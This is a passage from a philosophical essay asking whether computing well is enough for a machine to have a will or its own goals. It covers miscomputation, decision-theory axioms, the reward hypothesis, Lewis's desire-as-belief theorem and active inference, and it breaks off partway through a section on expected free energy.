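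Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, disagrees. His example is an electronic gate that adds two input voltages and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Suppose each input is either 0 or 5 volts and the threshold is 7 volts. The gate then switches on only when both inputs are 5 volts, so it computes AND. If wear lowers the threshold to 4 volts, one 5-volt input is enough, and the gate computes OR. Dewhurst agrees that the gate has malfunctioned as a component, but he denies that it has computed wrongly. A gate follows a rule just by responding as its structure makes it respond, and the worn gate still does that. In other cases he puts the fault on the designer, manufacturer, programmer or user. He cites Charles Babbage, the inventor of early mechanical computers, who was asked more than once whether his machine would give the right answers if people put in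 the wrong figures.

Dewhurst accepts that there are mismatches of the kind Tucker describes, so their disagreement is partly about what "computing correctly" means. But the meaning matters for the sufficiency claim. On Dewhurst's usage, anything that computes does so correctly, so if correctness were enough for a will, a single logic gate would have one. Requiring efficiency as well doesn't help much, because a program is efficient at producing some particular result, and a faster program often uses more memory. Somebody has to decide which result counts and whether time or memory matters more. On Tucker's usage, computing well is more demanding, but only because of something outside the machine.

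### Designers, natural selection and users

For manufactured machines, the designer's intention is the obvious candidate for what makes a computation good. If the adder's designer meant it for totals up to 255 and said so in the manual, a customer who enters 200 and 100 is misusing it. But brains had no designer, and Burgess adds that even a divine designer would not help us unless he had revealed which program he meant the brain to run.

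Natural selection might also give a mechanism a purpose, without a designer. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, contrasts the heart, whose purpose is to pump blood, with the mechanism that makes some eyes green, which has no purpose. Colombo and Piccinini describe two ways to explain such purposes. One is based on what a mechanism now contributes to an organism's goals, such as survival. The other is based on what the mechanism did in the past that led organisms to keep it, through evolution or learning. On the second view, a neural network could acquire a purpose through training even if no one had a precise purpose in mind.

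Burgess rejects the whole approach. He thinks an artificial heart is for pumping blood because its inventor meant it to be, but that a Darwinian can say only that a natural heart *does* pump blood. This seems too strict, since cardiologists who speak of heart failure apparently mean something by it. A second difficulty is closer to Kripke's. Suppose a trainer rewards a network for correct sums and never sets one with a total above 255. Addition and clock arithmetic would have earned the same rewards, so the training history doesn't favour either. Colombo and Piccinini acknowledge that biological functions may not fully determine what a system computes.

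These ideas about purpose are part of the "mechanistic account" of computation, which Piccinini set out in "Computing Mechanisms" (2007). On this account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to transform states according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the states are made of. The states need not represent anything. Because the mechanism has a function, it can fail to perform it, so the account allows for miscomputation. Maley objects that a rotating lawn sprinkler also has a purpose and follows a rule, which maps water pressure and nozzle position to a jet of water. The requirement that the rule not depend on the material is supposed to exclude sprinklers, but Maley argues that, depending on how one reads it, it either includes too much or excludes neurons too. Even if Piccinini can answer this, a sprinkler can also malfunction, so error is possible because a mechanism has a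 purpose, whether or not it computes.

The last candidate is the user. Dewhurst's *Rejecting the Received View* describes a gate that outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, this is an AND gate. If the user swaps the labels, the same gate computes OR. The paper also adapts Daniel Dennett's example of a vending machine built for American quarters that accepts Panamanian coins of the same size and weight. In New York, the machine's owner will regard a Panamanian coin as a fraud that the machine failed to reject, but in Panama the machine is there to accept that coin.

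Dewhurst concludes that what a machine's states represent depends on an observer, but what it computes does not, as long as we describe the computing in volts rather than ones and zeros. This keeps computation objective by leaving out the labels people use when they say a machine got a sum right. Letting the user decide instead raises the question of which user decides and what that person needs to know. Buechner (2018) raises this question but sets it aside in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*

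### Rocks that compute

If interpreting a system's states as symbols were enough to make it compute, we would have little reason to limit computation to computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun, whose temperature rises through four successive degrees. If we label the first and third degrees "0" and the second and fourth "1", the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, the same sequence as a circuit that keeps reversing its own output.

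Hilary Putnam turned this trick into a general argument in 1988. A physical object open to outside influences keeps changing without returning to exactly the same state. So we can list the steps in any run of a program and pair each one with the object's state at that moment. When the program returns to an earlier step, we give the object's new state the same label as the earlier one. By this argument, every such object computes everything a machine with a finite number of states can compute, as CMS Notes' *Computing Machines and the Philosophy of Mind* puts it in more technical terms. John Searle made a similar argument. *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, a post on a philosophy blog, gives the example of a piece of the Berlin Wall that implements Microsoft Word.

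Hardly anyone accepts this conclusion. It would ruin the computational theory of mind, which would then be true of everything, and also the sufficiency claim, since any pebble would compute as well as the best machine ever built.

David Chalmers discusses Searle's argument in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* and replies that an object that goes through the right states implements a program only if it would also have done so from a different starting state. At dusk the rock would cool from the first temperature instead of warming, so it does not implement the circuit. Chalmers also requires separate parts of the object to correspond to separate parts of the computation. To implement the eight-digit adder, a rock would need a distinct state for each of 65,536 pairs of numbers and would have to go from each state to the right result, which rocks don't do.

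This reply works against Putnam's version of the argument, and it makes what a machine computes as objective as any other fact about its causes and effects. Some critics still object that it allows every object to compute something, though that is much less alarming than every object computing everything. But Chalmers's condition concerns what a machine would do, and the adder would produce 44 if given 200 and 100. By this test it computes clock arithmetic correctly, so we can use the test to distinguish a machine from a rock, but not to establish that the machine has made a mistake.

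### The Chinese Room

Searle's best-known argument concerns meaning rather than error. In 1980 he imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook for manipulating them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he sends back answers so good that everyone takes him for a Chinese speaker, yet he understands none of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle reasoned that a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding. He concluded more generally that rules for manipulating symbols do not determine what the symbols mean.

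The "systems reply" is that Searle is only one part of the system, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. David Cole thinks the answers wouldn't be Searle's. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply will not describe Searle. Any understanding would belong to someone else, whose beliefs and desires came from the program and its database. Searle's ignorance therefore doesn't settle whether anyone understands Chinese, and neither does Cole's point.

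The "robot reply" concedes more to Searle. It adds cameras, wheels and arms to the computer, so that it can learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them, as a child does. Searle replied that signals from a camera would reach him in the room as just more symbols. That is true of the man in the room, but objects in the world would now cause the symbols, and many philosophers think such connections give words their meaning. If they are right, a machine could understand Chinese, but the program alone would not be enough.

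### Whose success is it?

When a calculator totals a bill correctly, the success seems to belong to the shopkeeper, because she wanted the total and the calculator met her standard. This is a problem for the view that willing is the same as computing well. Imagine two physically identical adders, one designed to give sums and the other to do clock arithmetic. Both give 44, which is correct in clock arithmetic but is not the ordinary sum. On this view, the second adder would have exercised its will by producing 44 and the first would not, although they differ only in what their designers intended.

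Defenders of the sufficiency claim can define good computation by the machine's own standard, such as its utility function, only if the machine already has that standard. They would then be assuming the goals that the claim was meant to explain.

A better reply is that human standards come from outside too. Evolution gave people their taste for sugar, and parents and teachers taught them to count and to keep promises. If a standard with an outside origin can never be one's own, then nobody has a will. Kripke's puzzle also began with people, and if no physical fact makes a machine an adder, it is hard to see how a physical fact could make a brain one. Feser thinks this kind of argument counts against computational accounts of the mind. Others will doubt the argument because it implies that people cannot add.

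The reply is right about origins, but people can turn against the standards that formed them. A woman who uses contraception frustrates the function for which evolution favoured sexual desire, yet by her own standards she has made no mistake. A man raised to obey his parents can decide that he owes them no obedience. Even Turing's clerk, whose employer chooses every sum, could point out that the employer has asked for the wrong one, do the work badly out of spite, or resign, none of which the adder can do.

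A more elaborate machine might store its standards and replace those that did badly by some further standard. Like the checking of inferences, this has to stop somewhere, in people as well as in machines. It may stop at what a person cares about after reflection or, as some philosophers hold, at a living thing's need to keep itself alive. So the fact that a machine's standards came from outside it is no reason to deny that it could have a will. But a clerk's ability to question a sum doesn't depend on how accurately or quickly the clerk adds, and a machine could match the clerk's arithmetic in every respect without having that ability.

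## Do theories of rational choice say what an agent should want?

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have developed theories of rational choice that are exact enough to program. If one of these theories also specified which outcomes to aim at, a machine that applied it correctly would not need anyone to supply its goals. The main theories don't do this, although some philosophers think a complete theory would.

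Suppose a machine can take action A, which leaves a door open with probability 0.8, or action B, which leaves it open with probability 0.3. An agent that wants the door open might give an open door a utility of 1 and a shut door 0. To find an action's expected utility, it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This gives 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, so the agent picks A. An agent that wants the door shut swaps the two utilities, gets 0.2 for A and 0.7 for B, and picks B. Both agents believe the same things about the door, and neither has made a mistake.

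More information wouldn't lead them to the same choice. If they learn that A opens the door 95 times in 100, the first agent has a stronger reason to choose A and the second to avoid it. We can use the calculation to criticise an agent that wants the door open and picks B, but not one that wants it shut.

### What the axioms require

Both agents follow expected utility theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or fitting means to ends. Its critics mostly object to how it handles infinite values, goods that have no common measure, vague probabilities and aversion to risk.

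The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known foundation in 1944. They started with preferences among lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each, and laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
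- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of them the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks X above Y and Y above Z, there is some mixture of X and Z that it likes exactly as much as Y.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains independence with an example. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.

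The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". Suppose someone would happily swap X for Y and Y for Z, but prefers X to Z. They make both swaps, then pay a little to exchange Z for X, and end up with X again and less money. This is a loss by their own standards, whatever X, Y and Z are. Completeness is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

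Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences obey the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The encyclopedia gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery that offers a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary. The numbers don't show whether she loves Cardiff or only dislikes it less than the other two cities.

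The theorem also doesn't restrict which outcomes get high utilities. If we reverse the sign of every utility, as with the chess program's scores, the new preferences still obey the axioms, because reversing a ranking adds no gaps or cycles and the agent is still indifferent between the same outcomes and gambles at the same odds. The two agents at the door are such a pair. This shows what the axioms permit, whereas the orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible, namely that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence.

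Decision theorists disagree about whether utilities are real features of an agent. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes realists, many of whom take utility to measure strength of desire, from constructivists, who regard it as a convenient way to describe preferences. On either view, an agent must have desires or preferences before anyone can write down its utility function.

### Knowledge, time and memory

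AI researchers began with a simpler theory. In 1982 Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field, proposed a "principle of rationality": if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell's agent has a body that can act, knowledge and goals. An observer who knows the agent's knowledge and goals can often predict what it will do without knowing anything about its circuits.

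Newell admitted that knowledge and goals together may still leave a choice open, and his example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king forces his daughter's lover to open one of two doors. The princess has found out which door hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, whom he would have to marry. She signals him to open one of them, and Stockton doesn't reveal which. She knows everything relevant about the doors, but she wants her lover to live and also wants him not to marry someone else, and no further fact about the doors would determine which matters more. Expected utility theory can resolve her dilemma only if she has already weighed one outcome against the other.

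Neither theory takes account of how long it takes to choose. A chess program might be certain to find the best move eventually, but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore proposed judging whole programs instead of single choices. A program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environments:

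$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is the set of environments it might face, each with a probability. V is the expected utility of running program l on the machine in those environments, and "argmax" gives the program with the highest V. Only finitely many programs fit into a machine's memory, so at least one must be the best.

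Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose a mail-sorting machine can use any of them to read addresses. If letters arrive every 6 seconds, the best program uses the 5-second procedure, because the 7-second one would cause a jam. With 8 seconds between letters, the 7-second procedure is best.

This standard for computing well is more exact than correctness and speed, and it explicitly depends on something outside the computation. Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as "external to the agent" and say that it defines the designer's problem. The best program need not represent the utility function at all, so the best possible mail-sorting program for a machine could contain no description of well-sorted mail. A saboteur who wanted letters to go astray could use the same formula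 to find the best program for misdirecting them.

Psychologists who study resource rationality apply a similar idea to people, asking whether a mental shortcut that looks like a mistake might be the best use of someone's limited time and attention. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) quotes a closely related definition by Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum, on which a rational agent looks for the decision with the highest expected utility while taking into account the computation needed to find it. Suppose a traveller could save about £2 by comparing train tickets for another ten minutes. Whether she should stop depends on how much she values those ten minutes, and therefore on what else she wants to do. Herbert Simon's older idea, that people take the first option that is good enough, also requires a standard for what counts as good enough.

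Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi find no single definition of a rational agent in AI. They suggest that language models have appeared irrational because researchers judged them by standards that differ from their training goals. A model could do well by one standard and badly by another, just as an adding machine that overflows can work as designed but give the wrong sum.

### Goals as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, called a reward, after each step and learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of such a number. Some philosophers base a theory of desire on reward, but Sutton's hypothesis is about how to express a goal.

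Bowling and colleagues worked out what conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If the preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, each history has a utility, and the reward for a step could be the amount by which it raises that utility. But this amount may depend on everything that has happened so far, which a machine with limited memory could not keep track of. Bowling and colleagues needed a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference, to get a reward that depends only on the latest step.

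Suppose an agent prefers one history to another, and we add the same step, t, to the beginning of both. The axiom requires the strength of the preference to change by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. If γ(t) is 0.9, for instance, the preference becomes a tenth weaker. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences obey all five axioms if and only if utilities have this form:

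$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

In words, the utility of step t followed by history h is the reward for t plus the utility of h, discounted by γ(t).

Some sensible goals break the fifth axiom. For example, a gardener might want a robot to water the roses on Saturday or Sunday, but not both. Watering them on Sunday is good only if the robot didn't water them on Saturday, so a reward that depends only on the latest step can't express this goal. The gardener can fix this by giving the robot a record of whether it has already watered the roses, which makes that information part of the latest step.

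Conditional goals can violate independence. Suppose a delivery firm wants its robot to deliver as many parcels as possible, provided that it breaks no more than one a day on average. On a careful route, the robot delivers six parcels a day and breaks one. On a fast route, it delivers ten and breaks two, so the firm prefers the careful route. Then suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning and stays in the depot if it lands tails. On average, it now delivers three parcels a day and breaks half a parcel on the careful route, or delivers five and breaks one on the fast route. Both routes meet the condition, so the firm now prefers the fast one. These preferences are irrational under the axioms, though many managers would find them reasonable.

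According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function also cannot encode a goal that involves incomparable values. For example, it could not represent the preferences of a judge who ranks neither justice nor mercy above the other but is not indifferent between them. Yet a robot that received one point for every parcel it smashed would satisfy all five axioms. The axioms restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, which is a poor guide to whether its goals are sensible.

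Bowling and colleagues prove their result both for an agent's own preferences and for those of a designer who wants the agent to do something. They also describe an efficient algorithm for turning preferences into rewards, but someone has to supply the preferences.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to words. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself and gets its meaning from the preferences that the whole set of rewards expresses. In the paper's example, a runner who hopes to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours tries to stay motivated by aiming to beat the previous day's time. If she rewards herself for each improvement but has no penalty for getting slower, her best strategy is to keep slowing down and speeding up again for ever. This maximises her reward, and we can call it a mistake only because we know she wanted to run a marathon.

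### Does consistency need a view about what matters?

As Thoma explains, several philosophers have worried that the axioms do not rule out any pattern of choices, because anyone can escape the charge of inconsistency by redescribing the outcomes. This defense would cover even circular preferences, which seem to be the clearest case of irrationality that has nothing to do with what an agent wants. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, which violates transitivity. He could say that juice when he might have had tea is a different outcome from juice when he might have had coffee. He then has four outcomes to rank instead of three, and his preferences no longer form a circle.

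John Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could prefer one to the other. If nobody could reasonably care which drink the man had turned down, the juice is the same outcome both times and his preferences are circular after all. On this view, we can't tell whether preferences are consistent until we know which preferences are reasonable. Philip Pettit instead counts outcomes as different if they differ in some quality the agent cares about. He doesn't restrict what the agent can care about, but caring about a quality has to be something more than preferring some outcomes to others.

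If Broome or Pettit is right, a machine could not get its goals just by making its preferences consistent. It would first need a standard for which differences between outcomes are worth caring about, or it would already have to care about some of them. James Dreier's more permissive rule counts outcomes as different whenever the agent actually prefers one to the other in some circumstances. It avoids both requirements, but the axioms then exclude much less.

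### Can a goal be irrational in itself?

Derek Parfit thought, contrary to Hume, that some preferences are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about his future much as other people do, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day and that he will hate it when it comes. Parfit considered this preference irrational because the day of the week is no reason to mind pain less.

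Before Tuesday, the man can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms by giving Tuesday's agony a utility of 0 and Wednesday's ache a utility of −1. Someone who accepts only instrumental standards could still criticize how his preferences change, because he might pay £10 on Monday to move his pain to Tuesday and then £100 on Tuesday to move it back.

We can remove this fault by changing the example. Imagine a robot that protects its parts from damage on every other day but never cares, on any day, about damage done on a Tuesday. Nobody could take its money in this way, because its preferences never change. Its policy still seems absurd, so inconsistency can't be all that is wrong with it. But Parfit's argument depends on how bad it is to be in agony. If the robot feels nothing and nobody else needs its parts, it's less clear what reason it has to prevent damage on Tuesdays.

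Thoma points out that if some ends are irrational in themselves, expected utility theory is at best an incomplete account of practical rationality. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) criticizes AI research on similar grounds. It objects to what Stuart Russell calls the "standard model", in which designers specify an objective and the machine finds efficient ways to achieve it. Russell came to reject this model because people are bad at specifying objectives, as King Midas was when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. He proposes machines that pursue human objectives without being certain what those objectives are. Such a machine would have an incentive to ask for guidance and to let people switch it off.

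Wright and Sparks regard this as progress but note that people sometimes want things that are not good. They think a machine should also consider which ends there is good reason to adopt, and that a machine that pursued pointless ends efficiently would not really be intelligent. A defender of the standard model could stop calling such a machine intelligent but maintain that it plans superbly.

Wright and Sparks's suggestion that a machine could respond to reasons for having one end rather than another is harder to dismiss. If such reasons exist and reasoning can discover them, a better reasoner might have better goals, which would support the claim that computation is sufficient for rational agency. But computing well would then have to include being right about what is worth doing. Wright and Sparks do not derive that standard from computation, and they doubt that machines will ever have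 the freedom that Kant thought autonomy required.

### Survival as a standard

The computer scientist Luis Pineda includes some ends in his definition of rationality. In *Entropy, Computing and Rationality* (2020), he calls a computing agent rational to the degree that its actions allow it to survive and improve its living conditions and those of other agents around it. By this standard, if there is a fire on the other side of the door, the agent that wants it open is probably less rational than the other agent, however well it calculates.

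Pineda thinks that Newell's principle, unlike his own, treats thought as pure symbol manipulation, cut off from perception and action. In one of Pineda's examples, a homeowner sees a puddle coming out of the kitchen. She works out whether a pipe has burst or a child has left the tap on, decides what to do, and plans how to do it. Her interests, values and affections contribute to the decision, and someone with different values might leave the puddle alone. Even in Pineda's account, then, an agent brings values to a decision.

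He also argues that a free decision requires some indeterminacy in whatever makes it, and that a Turing machine has none. He therefore proposes a form of computing in which an input can have several permitted outputs and the machine picks one at random. In an experiment, a memory system based on this idea recognised handwritten digits best when the indeterminacy was moderate. This is some evidence that indeterminacy can make a memory more flexible, but picking an output at random doesn't give a machine a reason to want that output.

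Pineda's definition seems too narrow for people. A composer with a year to live might spend it in an unheated room finishing a string quartet. This doesn't help her survive and worsens her living conditions, but it need not be irrational. The definition also doesn't settle what an agent should do when it can survive only at the expense of others.

A more basic difficulty is that machines may not have needs. Pineda says that an agent can be rational only if its intentions reflect its own needs and desires. Animals have needs because they die without food and water. A program that proves geometry theorems needs electricity to keep running, but it's hard to see why stopping would be bad for it, and proving theorems faster would not make stopping any worse.

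## Can wanting be reduced to believing or predicting?

Theories of rational choice require someone else to supply the agent's preferences. If wanting something were just a way of believing or predicting it, this would be unnecessary, because an account of how a machine forms its beliefs would also cover its desires. Some philosophers have proposed that wanting something is believing that it would be good, and some neuroscientists have proposed that it is predicting it.

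### Lewis's theorem

The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Hume that only desires move people to act. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) begins with a case that seems to count against this view. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and pleasant to work with. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe it would be good, all things considered, if Meane got the job. A belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replied that some desires are warm and others cold, and that a cold desire to hire the best candidate can also move you.

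An opponent can say that this cold desire just is the belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis turned the suggestion into an equation and tried to prove that rational agents cannot satisfy it. Let A be the proposition that the department hires Meane, and let Å (which Lewis pronounced "A halo") be the proposition that A would be good. Lewis ignored degrees of goodness, so A is either good or not. The "desire-as-belief thesis" is then:

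$$V(A) = P(Å)$$

V(A) is how much the agent values A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(Å) is how probable the agent thinks Å is. If you are 70 per cent sure that hiring Meane would be good, you want it to degree 0.7.

The proof needs two more assumptions. The first is that when you learn E, your new probability for anything is your old probability for it given E, which is the usual rule for learning from evidence. The second, Invariance, is that learning that A is true does not change how much you value A. For example, news of Meane's appointment may end your suspense, but you value the appointment as much as before.

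Under the thesis, your desire for A equals P(Å) before you learn A and P(Å | A), the probability of Å given A, afterward. By Invariance the two are equal, so A and Å must be independent and stay independent whatever else you learn.

A and Å don't stay independent. Lewis gave a simpler version of his proof in 1996, which *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell, 2017) sets out and then disputes. Suppose you start by giving A and Å a probability of 1/2 each and treating them as independent. A colleague who knows the result, and whose judgement you trust completely, tells you only that at least one is true. This rules out the case where both are false and leaves the other three cases equally likely.

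| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, and it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Hired, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not hired, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not hired, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Å is true in two of the three remaining cases, so its probability is now 2/3. But Meane gets the job in two of the three cases, and Å is true in one of those two, so the probability of Å given A is still 1/2. According to the thesis, you now want Meane hired to degree 2/3 but would want it only to degree 1/2 if you learned that it had happened, which violates invariance.

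The colleague's remark is contrived, but more ordinary news has the same effect. Suppose you hear that if the department has turned Meane down, it has probably made a mistake, and this moves a probability of 0.1 from the fourth case to the third. P(Å) rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while P(Å | A) stays at 0.5. Hájek and Pettit (2004) add in *Desire Beyond Belief* that saying desires match beliefs only roughly would not help, because the gap can be large and in either direction.

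### Which assumption should go?

*Defending desire-as-belief* (Price, 1989) replaces the equation with a conditional probability, V(A) = P(Å | A). You want Meane hired to the degree that you think it would be good given that it happens. In the example, this is 1/2 throughout, so the problem doesn't arise. According to Campbell, Lewis replied that Price's equation amounts to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. All rational agents would then want the same ultimate good. Lewis did not try to refute this view, but said it was not the right form of anti-Humeanism.

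The equation has the right form for someone who hopes to get goals out of reasoning. If there is such a G, and a machine could work out what it involves, better reasoning would give the machine better desires. But the equation doesn't show that such a G exists. If we replace G with the proposition that the department's budget rises, the equation describes an agent that values everything by its effect on the budget. The mathematics works equally well for either proposition, so what makes G special has to come from ethics.

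Hájek and Pettit keep the equation V(A) = P(Å) but drop the assumption that "A is good" is the same proposition before and after an agent's mind changes. Some theories of ethics deny that assumption. A subjectivist may think that "this is good" means "I approve of this", so what the sentence expresses depends on the speaker's state of mind. New evidence that changes the probabilities may then also change which proposition Å is, so the equation can still hold and the proof is blocked. But if believing that something is good is believing that I approve of it, the belief is true only if I already approve of it, and that approval looks like the desire the belief was meant to replace.

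Their other example avoids that circle. On many theories, the right action is the one with the best expected results according to the agent's own probabilities, so what counts as right also changes with the agent's beliefs. But the results can be good in a sense that doesn't depend on what the agent approves of. This doesn't explain why a being that judged an action right in this sense would want to do it.

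Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, point out that three claims cannot all be true:

- The desire for A always equals the belief that A is desirable.
- Learning that A is true never changes the desire for A.
- A and Å are sometimes correlated.

Humeans reject the first claim. Bradley and List show how a supporter of the thesis could reject the third instead. They treat each possible world as a pair of a factual state and an evaluative state, and multiply the probabilities of the two to get the probability of the world. Learning a fact therefore never changes a belief about values, so the first two claims hold as long as the agent learns only facts. The colleague's remark mixes fact and value, so it is not the kind of evidence they allow. This position is consistent, but it implies that no fact can be evidence about what is good in itself, and people often treat the testimony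 of those they admire as such evidence. Someone who finds this too strict can accept correlations between facts and values and give up the second claim, Invariance.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, think Invariance was wrong from the start. Lewis used a decision theory of Richard Jeffrey's, in which the value of a proposition is usually taken to measure how welcome the news of its truth would be. If you are almost certain to survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly news. In Jeffrey's theory, for any proposition B:

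$$V(B)P(B) + V(\text{not } B)P(\text{not } B) = V(T)$$

The proposition T is true whatever happens, so its value stays fixed. As B becomes certain, the second term shrinks to zero and V(B) approaches V(T), however much you wanted B at first.

Lewis defended Invariance by considering possibilities so detailed that they include a complete account of what is good. He placed a high value on the case in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer forever, although he was sure that pain is not good. Learning more about the world would not change such a valuation. Bradley and Stefánsson object that possibilities of this kind would have to include claims about their own goodness, and that someone can believe in facts about goodness without accepting possibilities that include such claims.

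They reject the simple thesis for another reason. If your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard and you are 95 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann, the thesis sets the value of saving her at 0.95. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, which would require an impossible probability of 1.9. Goodness therefore has to come in degrees, and desire has to match *expected* goodness, which works like expected utility. Broome had already shown in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) that this version is consistent with decision theory, and he thought that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept it.

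If Humeans can accept the equation, it cannot reduce desire to belief. Bradley and Stefánsson read the thesis as a requirement that rational agents' desires match their beliefs about the good. A Humean can agree that it is irrational to believe something is good and not desire it, and still hold that the belief and the desire are separate states. A machine could calculate the expected goodness of every option and act on none of them, like the program that only printed right answers about what ought to be done.

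Campbell thinks Lewis's proof also fails on its own terms. He argues that if the thesis is true, the probability of Å must be the conditional probability that a good state of affairs obtains given A. In that case, A and Å are not separate propositions that evidence could affect independently. But he notes that Lewis had an earlier theorem against propositions whose probabilities always match a conditional probability, so this defence depends on another disputed result.

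### Predictions and dark rooms

The other proposal leaves out goodness. In "active inference", a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the difference between the prediction and the input. It can revise the prediction, which is perception, or move the body until the prediction comes true, which is action. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, give the example of a hungry rat pressing a lever. On this view, the rat presses the lever because it expects not to be hungry, and pressing it makes that expectation correct. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark defend the view in *Controlled Optimism*, and Yon and colleagues quote them as holding that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions".

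Friston bases the theory on the more general principle that living things minimise surprise. In this technical sense, the surprise of an observation is −ln p, where p is the probability the organism's model assigns to it. An observation the model treats as certain has a surprise of 0. "Free energy" is never lower than surprise, so an organism that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

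Critics asked why, in that case, animals don't find a dark room and stay in it, since nothing there would surprise them. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this question as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist, who speaks for Friston, answers that surprise depends on the model. If a monkey's model assigns darkness and silence a probability of 0.01, each moment in the room has a surprise of about 4.6, and the monkey will leave. A cave beetle whose model assigns them 0.99 has a surprise of about 0.01 and will stay, as cave animals do.

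The theorist sees a dilemma here. If the model can contain any expectations, some model will fit whatever an animal does, and the principle is true by definition. If it can't contain such expectations, the principle implies that every animal will seek the dark room. In the same conversation, the physicist accepts the tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where the animals that exist are those fit to exist. This is a fair defence of the principle as a description of living things, but it means that the monkey's expectation of light and food comes from evolution and development, and that a monkey and a beetle can predict equally well and still head in opposite directions.

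Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the problem with examples less tied to survival. People dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity and read poetry, and sometimes they seek out surprise for the thrill of it. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimises prediction error over the long term will explore, because exploring now reduces later errors. This explains why an animal would investigate unfamiliar places, but it explains less convincingly why someone would ride the same rollercoaster many times.

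### Expected free energy

Seth and colleagues' reply relies on a quantity called expected free energy, which an agent calculates for each plan, or "policy", that it could follow. The agent then picks the plan with the lowest total. One common way to write it is as the sum of risk and ambiguity:

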